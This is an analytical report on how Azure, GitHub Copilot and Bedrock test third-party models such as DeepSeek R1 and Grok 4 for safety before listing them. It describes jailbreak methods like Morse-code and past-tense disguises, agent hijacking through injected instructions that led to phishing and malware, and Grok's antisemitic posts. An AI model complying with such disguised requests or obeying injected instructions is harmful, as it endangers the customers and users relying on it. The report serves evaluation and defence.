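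Almost all of this testing measures quality, such as whether the code works, whether the answers are right, how quickly they arrive and how often programmers accept them. GitHub wrote that it kept safety in mind too, but it described no test for harmful output. A model that repaired all 100 projects might also write ransomware on request. Even if all 4,000 tests had been harmful prompts, they could have shown a failure rate below 0.1% for only one kind of harm, in one language and at one setting.

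The current procedure includes more safety checks. GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot Chat describes a staged evaluation in which teams responsible for different parts of the product run their own benchmarks. A model has to match or beat set baselines before it advances, and a review board with members from several departments then decides whether to approve it. GitHub also carries out red teaming and tests for hate and unfairness, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions) and vulnerable code. For these tests, it adapted Foundry's evaluations to programming, using adversarial prompts and AI models that score the answers.

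The card names baselines for the share of tasks completed, the number of tokens used and the response time, but it gives no minimum result for safety. The board may well reject unsafe models, but customers can't tell what it would consider unsafe. The card also doesn't give any scores.

GitHub ran the evaluations with its safety components in place, so the results describe Copilot as a whole, which is sensible for a finished product. Like Fox's 0% for gpt-4o-mini, they don't describe the model alone. The same card says that prompts and responses go through content filters "when enabled", and that Copilot Chat "may include" such a filter "at times". If GitHub ran its tests with the filter on, the results are weaker evidence about requests the filter doesn't screen.

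It is also unclear from the documents how the board's decision fits with Copilot's automatic routing. GitHub says the board approves every model before users get it, yet on individual plans the "Auto" setting may choose models that GitHub is still evaluating. Perhaps the board first approves a model for limited use, and GitHub continues to measure its quality afterwards.

Organisations can bypass the review by using their own access key to connect Copilot Chat to a model from another service, such as Bedrock, Foundry or xAI. GitHub then makes the customer responsible for deciding whether the model is safe enough. Responses still pass through GitHub's systems, which may filter them.

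### Amazon's advice and OpenRouter's position

An Amazon spokesperson told Reuters in September 2026 that AI models should be released only when they are ready and safe (Deccan Chronicle, *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards*, 2026). People were arguing at the time about whether AI companies should slow down, but Amazon did not call for that.

The statement was about what AI labs should do before they release a model. It set no rule for what AWS does before listing one. A platform that trusts developers to test thoroughly could fully agree with the statement without running any tests itself.

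AWS asks customers to do a lot of the work themselves. When DeepSeek-R1 became available on Bedrock as a fully managed model in March 2025, AWS "strongly" recommended that customers add its Guardrails filters and use its model evaluation tools, according to Virtualization Review's *AWS First Cloud Giant to Offer DeepSeek R1* (2025). It also advised them to check the output for bias and monitor the results. AWS's general guidance is that testing with representative data is the only reliable way to tell whether a model suits a customer's purpose. It also tells customers to read each provider's policy first, in case the provider forbids what they plan to do.

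The advice is more urgent for open-source models. Raina, Zhang and colleagues write in *Protect DeepSeek model deployments with Protect AI and Amazon Bedrock* that it is essential to assess and reduce the risks before deployment. Two of the four authors worked for Protect AI, which sells tools for this. A disclaimer in AWS's *Predefined models*, part of a code sample, states that AWS does not control third-party models and that users should make their own independent assessment. The disclaimer covers the sample and is not part of Bedrock's terms.

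Like Microsoft, AWS separates other companies' models from its own in its contracts. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names AI21 Labs as the seller of the AI21 models on Bedrock, and customers who use them accept the seller's terms. AWS doesn't include a statement like Microsoft's about which models it has evaluated. Microsoft's customers know from its statement not to count on it having tested a Hugging Face model, while Bedrock's customers have to guess whether AWS has tested a third-party model. AWS could be testing the models privately, so the lack of a statement isn't evidence that it does no testing.

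AWS monitors models once customers are using them. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it may run classifiers on prompts and outputs, for third-party models as well as its own, to find harmful content. An older version of the page describes the process as fully automated, with no human review. Newer wording allows AWS to store or review inputs and outputs in limited circumstances, and makes customers responsible for the content they generate. The purpose is to catch customers who break the rules, although the same data could reveal that a new model produces harmful text unusually often.

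A gateway such as OpenRouter has to leave any scan of the model file to the company that runs the model. Several providers may run their own copies of the same weights, so the checks on a model can differ from one provider to another.

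## What happens when a model is offered before it has been evaluated?

Large platforms rarely list a famous model without any testing. More often they list it before outsiders can see any results, as Microsoft did with DeepSeek R1, or despite finding problems in testing, as Microsoft did with Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. GitHub Copilot's automatic routing can send some users' requests to models that GitHub is still evaluating.

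### DeepSeek R1 on Azure

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Nine days later, Microsoft added it to the catalogue now called Foundry, which then had about 1,800 models. Warren (2025) reported in The Verge article *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* that Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella had pushed engineers to test and deploy R1 quickly, and that the turnaround was unusually fast for Azure.

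Microsoft announced that its red teaming and other tests of R1, some of them automated, had been "rigorous". It didn't publish the results, such as an attack success rate, or say which harms it had tested for. It turned on a content filter by default but let customers opt out.

On 31 January, two days after the listing, researchers from the network company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that R1 had failed every one of their tests, according to Fortune (2025). Cisco said the researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. For each request, a program searched for a way to make R1 comply. The team ran R1 at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. Software detected refusals, and people helped verify the successful attempts. The program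 succeeded on all 50 requests, and the assessment cost less than $50.

Cisco counted a success whenever the program found a jailbreak for a request, however many attempts it took. R1 could therefore have refused some prompts even though the success rate was 100%. That rate isn't comparable with Fox's figures, which count individual attempts. Because the sample was 50 requests, the program's true failure rate on such requests could also be as high as about 6%.

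R1 was less of an outlier than the headlines suggested. The program succeeded on 26% of requests with OpenAI's o1 and 36% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. But Futurism reported 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1, which differs from R1's result by only two of the 50 requests and could easily be chance. Cisco also had a commercial interest, since it sells a product that tests models in a similar way, and it recommended that companies buy third-party guardrails.

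Cisco's test shows little about R1 as Azure customers received it, and Cisco did not mention Azure. Azure's default filter would probably have blocked some of Cisco's successful attacks and missed others, because cybercrime and misinformation fall largely outside the categories it covers.

Customers learned of R1's main weakness from Cisco rather than Microsoft, through a test that cost $50. Since so little money was enough to expose it, Microsoft's red team presumably found it too, which would mean Microsoft listed the model knowing about it. If the red team missed it, its testing wasn't very rigorous.

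A larger evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, followed on 30 September 2025, eight months after the listing. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, a later version of R1, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the version that Azure listed in January presumably did no better.

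CAISI also tested whether malicious instructions could divert agents from the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents on the leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Hijacking matters more to an ordinary business than whether R1 will explain a crime to someone determined to ask, because a hijacked agent harms the customer who built it.

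The evaluation had a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary used the results to declare that American AI "dominates". The comparison may also have been uneven. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models' weights locally. That is almost certainly not true of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, whose weights are not public. If CAISI tested those two through their developers' services, their scores may reflect safeguards that the DeepSeek models lacked when run locally. Even so, the gap between 94% and 8% is probably too wide for safeguards to explain all of it, and Cisco's much smaller test supports the same conclusion.

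### Grok 4 on Azure

Microsoft took far longer over Grok 4. Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI changed the instructions for its Grok chatbot on the social network X, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The chatbot then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, days after the posts began. Fortune (2025) reported that a week after the release, xAI still hadn't published any safety tests of the model, although the company had committed at a summit in Seoul the year before to being open about risk assessments.

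Microsoft had been preparing to launch Grok 4 on Azure at about that time. Warren's sources told him that the posts caused alarm inside the company and that it red-teamed the model throughout July. One source called some of the early reports "very ugly". Microsoft usually lists OpenAI's new models on the day of release, but in August it was preparing a private preview of Grok 4 for a handful of customers, which gave it more time.

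Warren didn't name his sources, and Microsoft refused to give him an attributable statement. Its own model card later bore them out. When Microsoft opened Grok 4 to all Foundry customers on 29 September, 82 days after the model's release, it described a month of close work with xAI and a "suite of safety tests and compliance checks". It also warned that Grok 4 was "not a deploy and forget model". The card, Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025), was blunter:

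- Microsoft had found Grok 4 "less aligned" than the other models it had evaluated and sold directly. It scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks and was more likely to produce harmful content.
- Grok 4 might produce explicit content more readily than other models.
- Some kinds of harm might fall outside what Azure's content filter covers, so customers should run their own evaluations before using the model in production.

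Microsoft also put safety benchmark results in a separate tab of the card. That is far more than it had disclosed about R1 at launch, and customers could use the results to compare Grok 4 with other models. But Microsoft didn't publish the July results, so outsiders can't tell whether the month of joint work made the model safer or mainly produced better warnings.

The caution was also uneven. By the time Grok 4 went live, Foundry already offered three other Grok models, including two versions of the lighter Grok 4 Fast. Microsoft's announcement described what each was good for but not how the company had tested them.

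Microsoft has kept listing Grok models that do badly in its tests. In two later cards, *grok-4-20-reasoning* and *grok-4.3*, Microsoft called the models "less safe" than others it sells directly and reported significantly higher jailbreak success rates. It listed the first as generally available and the second as a preview. It now requires customers to use both its content filter and safety instructions with these models, whereas it only recommended them in the Grok 4 card. Even so, it expects that these safeguards "will probably not mitigate all the risks".

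A poor evaluation doesn't necessarily keep a model out of the catalogue. With the Grok family, it led to a delay, a warning and eventually stricter conditions. These cards don't mention a minimum score below which Microsoft would refuse to sell a model.

### GitHub's evaluation models

Foundry customers who choose Grok 4 can at least read the warning first, but some Copilot users may get a model with known weaknesses without choosing it.

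GitHub uses the term "evaluation models" for a group that includes leading open-source and open-weight models. Its tests found that some may do worse than other models on security-related prompts or other kinds of prompt. It doesn't identify the weaker models or give their scores. Doing worse on security-related prompts could mean that a model writes more vulnerable code or that it helps attackers more readily. GitHub advises checking code with several models and thorough human review, which suggests that it mainly means vulnerable code.

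A user would struggle to tell which models these are. In May 2026, GitHub labelled each Copilot model as either generally available or in public preview, and marked none as an evaluation model. It also reserves the right to add, change or remove evaluation models without notice.

In June 2026, GitHub allowed its automatic routing setting, "Auto", to serve evaluation models to individual users unless they opt out (*Evaluation models in auto for individual plans*). Then, on 24 June, it made Auto the only way to select a model on the Free and Student plans, as Roboin Blog's *GitHub removes manual model selection from Copilot Free and Student plans* (2026) reported. GitHub also dropped the "Preview" label from models released by Microsoft, saying in its official notice, *Changes to model selection for Free and Student plans*, that users no longer needed such labels to guide their decisions.

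Each change is defensible by itself, but the combination is harder to defend. A student who knows about evaluation models can still turn them off, but she can't pick a model she has reason to trust. Students are also probably worse than professional programmers at spotting security flaws in the code they get back.

GitHub is more cautious with companies than with individual users. It offers evaluation models only to individuals. GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) announced on 29 July that new models GitHub has declared generally available would be on for business customers unless an administrator objects. Administrators had 28 days to change the setting before enforcement began on 26 August. Open-weight models and models that require data retention stay off by default, according to GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* (2026). Claude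 Fable 5.2, which requires data retention, was therefore off for business customers when it arrived in November (GitHub, 2026). Individual users can use new models immediately, under a change described in GitHub's *Simplified Copilot model enablement experience for individual users*.

The rules for routing may have changed again. In October, GitHub (2026) launched Copilot Fusion, which can use several models on one task, for example by having one draft an answer and another criticise it. Fusion is available on every plan, and GitHub automatically moved research preview participants from Auto to Fusion. In November, GitHub (2026) extended it to the web, mobile devices and Visual Studio and added more models. In the October announcement, GitHub says that Fusion uses only models that a company's policies allow but doesn't mention evaluation models, so it is unclear whether an individual's opt-out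 from June carries over to Fusion.

Romain Masseboeuf, an engineer at the tyre maker Michelin, tested whether routing obeys company policies. In September 2026 he sent Auto about 700 requests and examined the 644 routing decisions that it logged. In *Why we turned Copilot's Auto mode off by default*, Masseboeuf (2026) reports that Auto used six of the eleven models Michelin allowed and none of the sixteen it had disabled. That is reassuring for companies, although many of his requests were repeats, which makes the evidence weaker than the number of decisions suggests. His test doesn't show how often individual users get evaluation models, because Michelin isn't on an individual plan.

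### Exposure, weaknesses and harm

People arguing about these cases often go from saying that customers could use a model to saying that it failed a test, and then that it did damage. There is much less evidence for the second claim than for the first, and even less for the third.

When a model is offered before it has been evaluated, people are certain to be exposed to it, but nobody outside the companies can measure how many. Microsoft didn't say in its launch announcement how many customers it expected to use R1 on Azure, and GitHub doesn't say in its documentation how many people have received an answer from an evaluation model. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek models from sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. That increase shows how fast the models spread, but not how many people used them, since one download might serve a single hobbyist or a company with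 a million users. None of these downloads went through Azure's hosted service.

The evidence that models have weaknesses is much better. Cisco and CAISI measured weaknesses in R1, Microsoft measured them in Grok, and GitHub acknowledges that some evaluation models do worse on security. These results come from people trying to make a model fail, often without the filters that customers would have, so they show what could go wrong but not how often it does.

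There is very little evidence of harm. Microsoft, Cisco, NIST and the press coverage of R1 and Grok 4 don't describe anyone harmed through the Azure versions. GitHub's notices don't mention a security breach that began with code from an evaluation model.

The clearest real incident is the Grok chatbot's behaviour on X in July 2025. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes an expert who thought changes to Grok had encouraged it to reproduce toxic material. In May, the chatbot had denied the Holocaust and repeatedly brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to its system prompt. Azure customers write their own system prompts, so testing the model before listing it might not have predicted either episode. Both are fair grounds for doubting xAI's care, as Microsoft seems to have done, but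 they don't show what happens when a cloud platform lists a model early.

The lack of reported harm on Azure and Copilot is only weak evidence of safety. Posts on X are public, but a company whose support assistant writes something vile to a customer will usually keep quiet about it. Insecure code is even harder to trace, because an attacker might exploit a flaw a year after a programmer accepted Copilot's suggestion, when few people would ask which model wrote it. In principle, a company could find out. Copilot's command-line tool recorded the model chosen for each of Masseboeuf's routed requests, so investigators could match later vulnerabilities to the models that produced them. We would learn more about the actual harm from evaluation models from a study like that than from more jailbreak tests.

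### The case for listing early

Platforms and their defenders have some good reasons for not waiting, though the reasons cover fewer cases than they first appear to.

One reason to offer a model before evaluating it is to give developers more choice. In the R1 announcement, Microsoft stressed how fast developers could experiment with new models and compare them, and described R1 as powerful and cost-efficient. A company that pays by the token benefits from a cheaper model that does the same work, and each week of testing delays that benefit. A developer who wants to try R1 on harmless data doesn't need anyone's permission to take that risk.

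Choice is more useful to customers when they know what they are choosing. Microsoft could have published R1's results on the day it listed the model, as it later did for Grok 4, without delaying the listing. Customer choice also doesn't justify offering evaluation models on the Free and Student plans, where users can't choose. GitHub says it offers these models to provide the most advanced coding suggestions available. They may well do that on average, but users can't avoid the models that do badly on security while keeping the rest.

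A better argument for offering a model before evaluating it is that real use finds faults that testers miss. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests would take about 300,000 test prompts without a failure. A popular service handles that many requests quickly, and its users are far more varied than any test suite, so longer testing before the listing cannot fully replace real use.

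The faults in these cases were not nearly that rare, though. Cisco found R1's weakness with 50 requests, and Microsoft's own staff found Grok 4's before the public listing. Neither discovery required offering the model to all of Azure's customers. Use also reveals some faults better than others. People complain when a model refuses a reasonable request or breaks their code, but someone who gets the malware he asked for has no reason to report it, and a programmer can't report a security flaw he doesn't notice. Unless the platform itself looks for such failures, early listing will mostly uncover harmless ones.

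The third argument is that open weights are available anyway. Anyone could download R1 from 20 January, so Microsoft couldn't have kept it from a determined criminal by leaving it out of the catalogue. The criminal would probably prefer a private copy, with no filter and no company watching. NIST (2026) made a related point in July about GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that seemed more resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking than its Chinese rivals. NIST said that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust they are.

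This argument is right about criminals but much less persuasive about everyone else. R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many to run on an ordinary computer. Microsoft advertised that a customer could have a working connection to it on Azure in under a minute. Listing therefore brought R1 to businesses that would never have hosted it themselves, and those businesses are the ones harmed if an attacker hijacks their agents. In the same announcement, Microsoft called the platform "trusted" and "secure", which some customers will have taken as a judgement on the model.

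A stronger version of the argument is that some customers would have used R1 through another service, perhaps one with no filter, if Azure hadn't offered it. The Azure listing probably reduced the risk for them, but it increased the risk for customers who would otherwise have stayed with a more resistant model. The net effect depends on the size of each group, and there are no figures. Even so, the argument can't justify listing Grok 4, whose weights were not public when Azure listed it, or routing people to a model they didn't ask for.

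Commercial pressure may explain more than any of these reasons. Warren wrote that Microsoft was keen to establish itself as the company that hosts everyone's models, and it added Grok 3 to Azure just in time for its developer conference in May 2025. A platform benefits from being first to offer a model, but that doesn't give customers a reason to accept more risk.

The case for listing a model early is fairly strong when developers pick the model themselves, can see the test results and have a filter switched on, but weak when the platform picks for them. Much of the disagreement is about whether a platform can easily undo a bad listing, since one that can remove a model within hours has less reason to wait.

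### Withdrawing a model that customers depend on

Platforms often remove models, usually because newer ones have replaced them. On 18 September 2026, GitHub announced that it would retire several Copilot models in mid-October, giving customers about four weeks' notice (GitHub, 2026). For an earlier group, it set a single date, 1 September, for removal from every part of Copilot, including chat, agents and code completion (GitHub, *Copilot usage metrics API adds agent app activity*).

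Another ten models are leaving between 16 November and 18 December, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements*.

Customers need the notice because they build around particular models. They adjust their prompts until a model behaves well, put its name in their software and test the result. When the model is withdrawn, they have to repeat much of this with the replacement, and the most careful customers have the most work to repeat. GitHub turns replacements on by default, so a company that accepts the default gets a new model even if no one there has tested it. Administrators who turned the default off have to approve a replacement before their programmers can use it.

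Four weeks' notice makes sense for a planned retirement, but it would be far too long if a platform discovered that a model was leaking customers' passwords. Removing the model at once would protect users but could break every application that relied on it, perhaps including a hospital's or a bank's. This choice becomes harder as the model gains customers, so platforms have good reason to find serious faults before offering it.

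GitHub has avoided part of the problem with evaluation models by warning users not to rely on them, so it can remove one without notice and without breaking a promise. Automatic routing also helps, which is probably the best safety argument for it. If GitHub finds a fault in a model, it can stop sending it requests, and most users won't have to change anything.

According to Masseboeuf, GitHub's documentation says that if Auto can't select any of the models a company allows, it falls back on GPT-5.3-Codex, even if the company has disabled that model. He never saw this happen in 644 decisions, but a company that permits only a few models might run out of them after a sudden withdrawal.

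A platform can also keep a model but tighten the conditions for using it, as Microsoft did when it made its filter and safety instructions compulsory for later Grok models. This way, customers don't have to switch models, but it works only if the safeguards address the model's faults, and Microsoft doubts that they address all of Grok's.

A platform cannot recall every copy of a model it withdraws. When Microsoft listed R1, it also announced smaller versions that customers could run on their own Windows computers. Removing R1 from the catalogue would close the hosted service, but those copies would keep working. Withdrawing a model also doesn't fix what it has already produced. If an evaluation model wrote insecure code in July and GitHub dropped the model in August, the code would still be running in customers' products until someone found it.

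## How far can automation and triage speed up testing?

Contreras (2025), in *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, ran the same safety test on 20 models between 21 May and 9 June 2025. At two team-weeks per model, testing that many would take one team 40 weeks. His test was much less thorough, with 250 prompts per model, all in English, but it shows how automation saves time. Software wrote the prompts and labelled the answers, and a person checked about one answer in twenty.

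A platform can also save time through triage, by giving every model a short test and keeping the long tests for the models most likely to need them. Triage works only if the short test is reasonably accurate, which depends largely on the judge model.

### An automated run, step by step

Fox tested her shop chatbot with Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent. Thigpen (2025), in *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent*, presented the tool as a way round a bottleneck, since red teaming by skilled people takes a lot of time and money. A run has seven steps:

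1. The tester chooses the harms to test for. Microsoft offers hate and unfairness, sexual content, violence and self-harm, along with copyrighted text, vulnerable code and unfounded guesses about people's personal characteristics.
2. The tool draws on a stock of seed prompts, which are plain requests for harmful content. Microsoft supplies up to 100 for each of the first four harms, and testers can add their own.
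3. The tool disguises the seeds with PyRIT, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft's red team. It can write a request in Morse code, move it into the past tense or approach the subject gradually over several turns. Testers can also chain disguises, for example by encoding a request and then applying a cipher to the result.
4. The tool sends each disguised prompt to the target, which can be a bare model or a finished application, and records the reply.
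5. A judge model labels the reply as a success or failure for the attacker.
6. The tool calculates the attack success rate and breaks it down by type of harm and difficulty of attack.
7. People read the results, look for labelling mistakes and decide what to do.

With 400 seeds and 20 disguises, the tool could produce 8,000 attacks in one run, though they would provide far less evidence than 8,000 independent trials. Some of the disguises also test ability as much as safety. A small model that can't read Morse code will appear to resist every attack written in it, while a more capable model can read the request and has to refuse it.

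In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) extended the tool to agents. The tester describes what the agent must never do, such as scoring people's social behaviour, and what it may do only with approval, such as moving money. The tool drafts a list of these actions, and a person has to confirm or edit it before the run starts. The tool then writes attacks to suit the agent's tools, and the judge examines the agent's tool calls as well as its text. The test for data leaks is cruder because it searches the output for anything in the format of, say, a bank account number, and counts a match as a leak even if the model made the number up.

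Someone has to spend time on that list of actions, but a platform could do that work once for a standard agent and then plug each new model into the same agent. After the first run, each additional model would require mainly computing time and human review.

### Turning a written policy into tests

The AI Red Teaming Agent tests for a fixed set of harms, which may not match a platform's own rules. ASSERT, an open-source framework that Microsoft released in June 2026, generates tests from a policy written in ordinary language. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* explains the process.

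Suppose the policy forbids unsafe health advice. ASSERT expands that phrase into a detailed definition that covers edge cases, such as the difference between explaining what a drug does and telling a patient to change the dose. From this definition it drafts a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours, which a policy expert can correct. It then writes test cases across conditions the developer chooses, such as the type of user or the tools available. Some cases are harmless, so the test can also catch a model that refuses too much. ASSERT runs the cases and records each tool call, intermediate step and final answer. A judge model then compares the record with the relevant rule, gives a verdict and cites the action that justified it.

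In Microsoft's worked example, a travel-planning agent violated the policy in 60% of cases (three of five scenarios) and refused too much in 40% (two of five). Five scenarios are too few to measure failure rates, but the example shows why it helps to score the two kinds of failure separately. A single score would hide that the agent was both too lax and too strict.

Microsoft compared ASSERT with a simpler in-house test generator on five behaviours and three models. ASSERT's tests covered about 1.2 times as much of the behaviour being tested. More usefully for a platform, they separated strong systems from weak ones over four times as well and included about half as many cases on which every model behaved the same way. A case that every model passes costs money to run but doesn't help anyone choose between them. Because Microsoft ran the study itself against its own baseline, the gain over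 other companies' tools may be smaller.

ASSERT still requires skilled work, but moves it to the start of the process. Microsoft warns that vague policies produce vague tests, and it doesn't regard the results as a certificate of compliance. But a platform's policy changes much less often than its list of models, so a week of careful work on the policy could serve hundreds of listings.

### The 20-model study

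Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the testing tool he used. He wrote ten policies on subjects such as self-harm, copyright and impersonation, and the tool generated 25 prompts for each. He ran the prompts on 20 models and collected 5,000 responses. He accessed 14 of the models through Amazon Bedrock, so an outsider with an ordinary account can test a good part of a cloud catalogue.

A second AI system then checked whether the judge had applied each policy consistently. It found problems with 24 prompts, and Contreras dropped them, leaving 226 prompts and 4,520 responses. One of the dropped prompts asked for the exact text of *War and Peace*, which the judge was supposed to treat as a copyright violation, although Tolstoy's original is out of copyright.

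The average share of safe responses ranged from 86.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Cohere's Command R. Scores varied even more by subject, averaging 95.7% on misinformation but only 24.3% on privacy and impersonation, where the best model scored 45.5%. Those low scores probably reflect, in part, disagreement about the rules. The test's policy, which any platform using the test would also adopt, forbids text falsely attributed to real people, and Contreras acknowledges that developers may see some of this as satire.

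After correcting for the number of comparisons, Contreras found no significant difference between any two models, which he attributes to the small sample. His choice of statistical test probably mattered too, because it treated each model as ten scores, one per policy, and those scores varied so much that they hid the differences between models. If the 226 prompts are treated as independent trials instead, the gap between Haiku and Command R is more than eight standard errors, far too large to be chance. But the top six models are much closer, scoring between 83.1% and 86.2%, a difference of about seven prompts.

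A test of this size can therefore identify a poor model but can't rank the good ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of telling a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate. Twelve models got full marks on misinformation, but only 22 prompts were left on that subject, so any of them could have a true failure rate of nearly 13%.

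### How the judge's mistakes change the score

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of harmful replies that it marks as harmful. Its specificity, t, is the share of harmless replies that it marks as harmless. If p is the true rate of harmful replies, the rate that the judge reports, q, is made up of the harmful replies it catches and the harmless ones it wrongly flags:

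q = s × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p)

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this equation to show how judges distort attack success rates. Rearranging it gives the true rate:

p = (q − (1 − t)) / (s + t − 1)

Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, which sounds fairly accurate, and suppose it reports that 8% of a model's replies are harmful. The true rate is (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 3.5%. In 1,000 replies, the numbers look like this:

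| | Judge marks harmful | Judge marks harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually harmful | 32 | 3 | 35 |
| Actually harmless | 48 | 917 | 965 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Most of the flagged replies are false alarms because harmless replies far outnumber harmful ones. This judge would flag 5% of the replies from a model that never did anything harmful. If it flagged 4%, the formula would give a negative rate, meaning that the assumed specificity was too low for that model or that the sample was unlucky.

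The correction changes the gaps between models but not their order, unless the judge is more accurate on some models than on others. Suppose the judge flags 8% of model A's replies and 7% of model B's, but wrongly flags only 2% of B's harmless replies, perhaps because B refuses in plainer language. B's true rate is then (0.07 − 0.02) / 0.88, or about 5.7%, compared with 3.5% for A. A platform that relied on the raw scores would prefer B, even though it is less safe.

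A judge model can be equally accurate on two systems and still score them differently, because it makes different kinds of mistake on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems are equally unsafe and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet one system scores 46% and the other 60%. The researchers also cite a study of real models in which the judges often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. They also cite evidence that judge models favour their own output, which is a problem for a platform that uses one developer's model to judge all the others.

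### Measuring the judge

A platform needs to know s and t to apply the correction. It can't get either from Microsoft's comparison of human and automated labels, because the published results describe the match rates only in words. The people and the judge also used different guidelines, which had diverged most for hate and unfairness, so some mismatches may come from the different rules rather than from mistakes by the judge.

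A published match rate wouldn't have been enough to show that the judge catches harmful samples. If 95% of the samples are harmless, a judge that marks everything as harmless agrees with people 95% of the time and catches nothing. The 80% to 90% agreement that Microsoft reports between ASSERT's judges and people has the same limitation. Human reviewers agreed with each other only about 90% of the time, so the labels used to measure the judge also contain errors or honest disagreements.

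Contreras gives enough detail to correct for the judge's errors. One person, who couldn't see the judge's labels, rated 226 responses. The judge had caught 91% of the unsafe ones, and its specificity works out at about 0.94. Correcting the whole study's results with these figures lowers Haiku's rate of unsafe responses from 13.8% to about 9% and raises Command R's slightly, from 47.6% to about 49%. The judge therefore overstated the unsafe rate most for the safest models. It may also have been less accurate than these figures suggest, because Contreras had already removed the prompts on which it was inconsistent.

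For a model that rarely fails, 226 labels are too few to estimate the harmful rate reliably, because the judge's specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.89 to 0.97. If the judge reported a harmful rate of 8%, a specificity of 0.97 would imply a true rate of about 5.7%, but at 0.89 the formula would give a negative number. To estimate specificity to within one percentage point, people would need to label about 1,800 harmless replies. At 30 seconds each, that would take 15 hours, and the platform might have to repeat the work for each model because the judge's accuracy can vary between them.

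Having people read everything the judge flags is often quicker. In a test with 3,000 replies and a reported rate of 8%, they would read 240 replies, which takes about two hours and removes nearly all the false alarms. Harmful replies that the judge misses are much harder to find. With the judge in the table, about 11 would be among the 2,760 replies it passed, and a random sample of 500 of those would contain only two on average.

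### When the score measures the wrong thing

Even a perfect judge can produce a misleading score. Microsoft said in its 2026 transparency report that its researchers had found "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in judge models. Chouldechova and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, describe several of these gaps.

One study sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a version of Meta's Llama 2 without disguising them, and repeated each request 50 times at a setting that made the replies very random. It counted a request as successful if any of the 50 replies was harmful, and 83% succeeded. An earlier study that sent the same requests once each had reported 31%. The studies used different judges and settings, but repetition probably explains most of the increase.

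As with Cisco's and Fox's figures, a platform can't compare one model's rate over many attempts with another's rate for a single attempt. The single-attempt rate is closer to what an ordinary user would experience, while the rate over many attempts reflects what a persistent attacker would get.

Another gap is that some of the 160 requests weren't harmful, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers thought only one of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity clearly did. A model that answers such harmless requests helpfully gets a bad safety score it doesn't deserve. An automated generator can write thousands of these prompts as easily as good ones, so someone should read a sample before the run starts.

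### Triage

The platform described earlier, with eight teams and ten new models a week, could complete only four full tests a week. If an automated screen takes half a day of a team's time per model, mostly for reading flagged replies, screening all ten models would take five of the 40 team-days available each week, leaving time for three and a half full tests. The platform would complete half a full test less each week, but every model would get at least some testing.

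The queue stops growing if the screen sends on no more models than the teams can fully test. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten has a serious weakness, and the screen flags 80% of the weak models and 20% of the others. Out of 100 models, it flags 26. The teams can test 35 in the ten weeks it takes for 100 models to arrive, so they keep up, but two weak models are among the 74 that pass the screen.

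The platform should probably spend its nine spare tests on models picked at random from those 74. It is unlikely to catch both weak models, but over a year it would run about 47 of these random tests and expect to find one or two weak models. Without them, it could not estimate how often its screen fails.

The screen should consist of attacks that distinguish safe models from unsafe ones, which aren't necessarily the attacks that succeed most often. In Kaur's illustrative example, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If a model withstands the campaign, the odds that it is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, the odds would fall only to two-thirds of what they were. A platform can identify informative attacks by running them on one model it knows is weak and another it knows is robust.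 Kaur says that laboratories routinely build weak reference models but almost never report how their tests perform on them.

Some models deserve a full test whatever the screen shows. Four things should decide which:

- Capability matters because a model that can run code or find security flaws can do more damage when it fails. An embedding model can skip most of the tests.
- Expected use matters because a fault in a popular model reaches more people. A model that automatic routing may choose should count as popular from the first day, since users won't have picked it themselves.
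- Origin matters because a developer with a record of careful testing gives the platform more to go on than an anonymous uploader does.
- Difference from a tested relative matters because some new models are small updates of old ones, while others only share a name with them.

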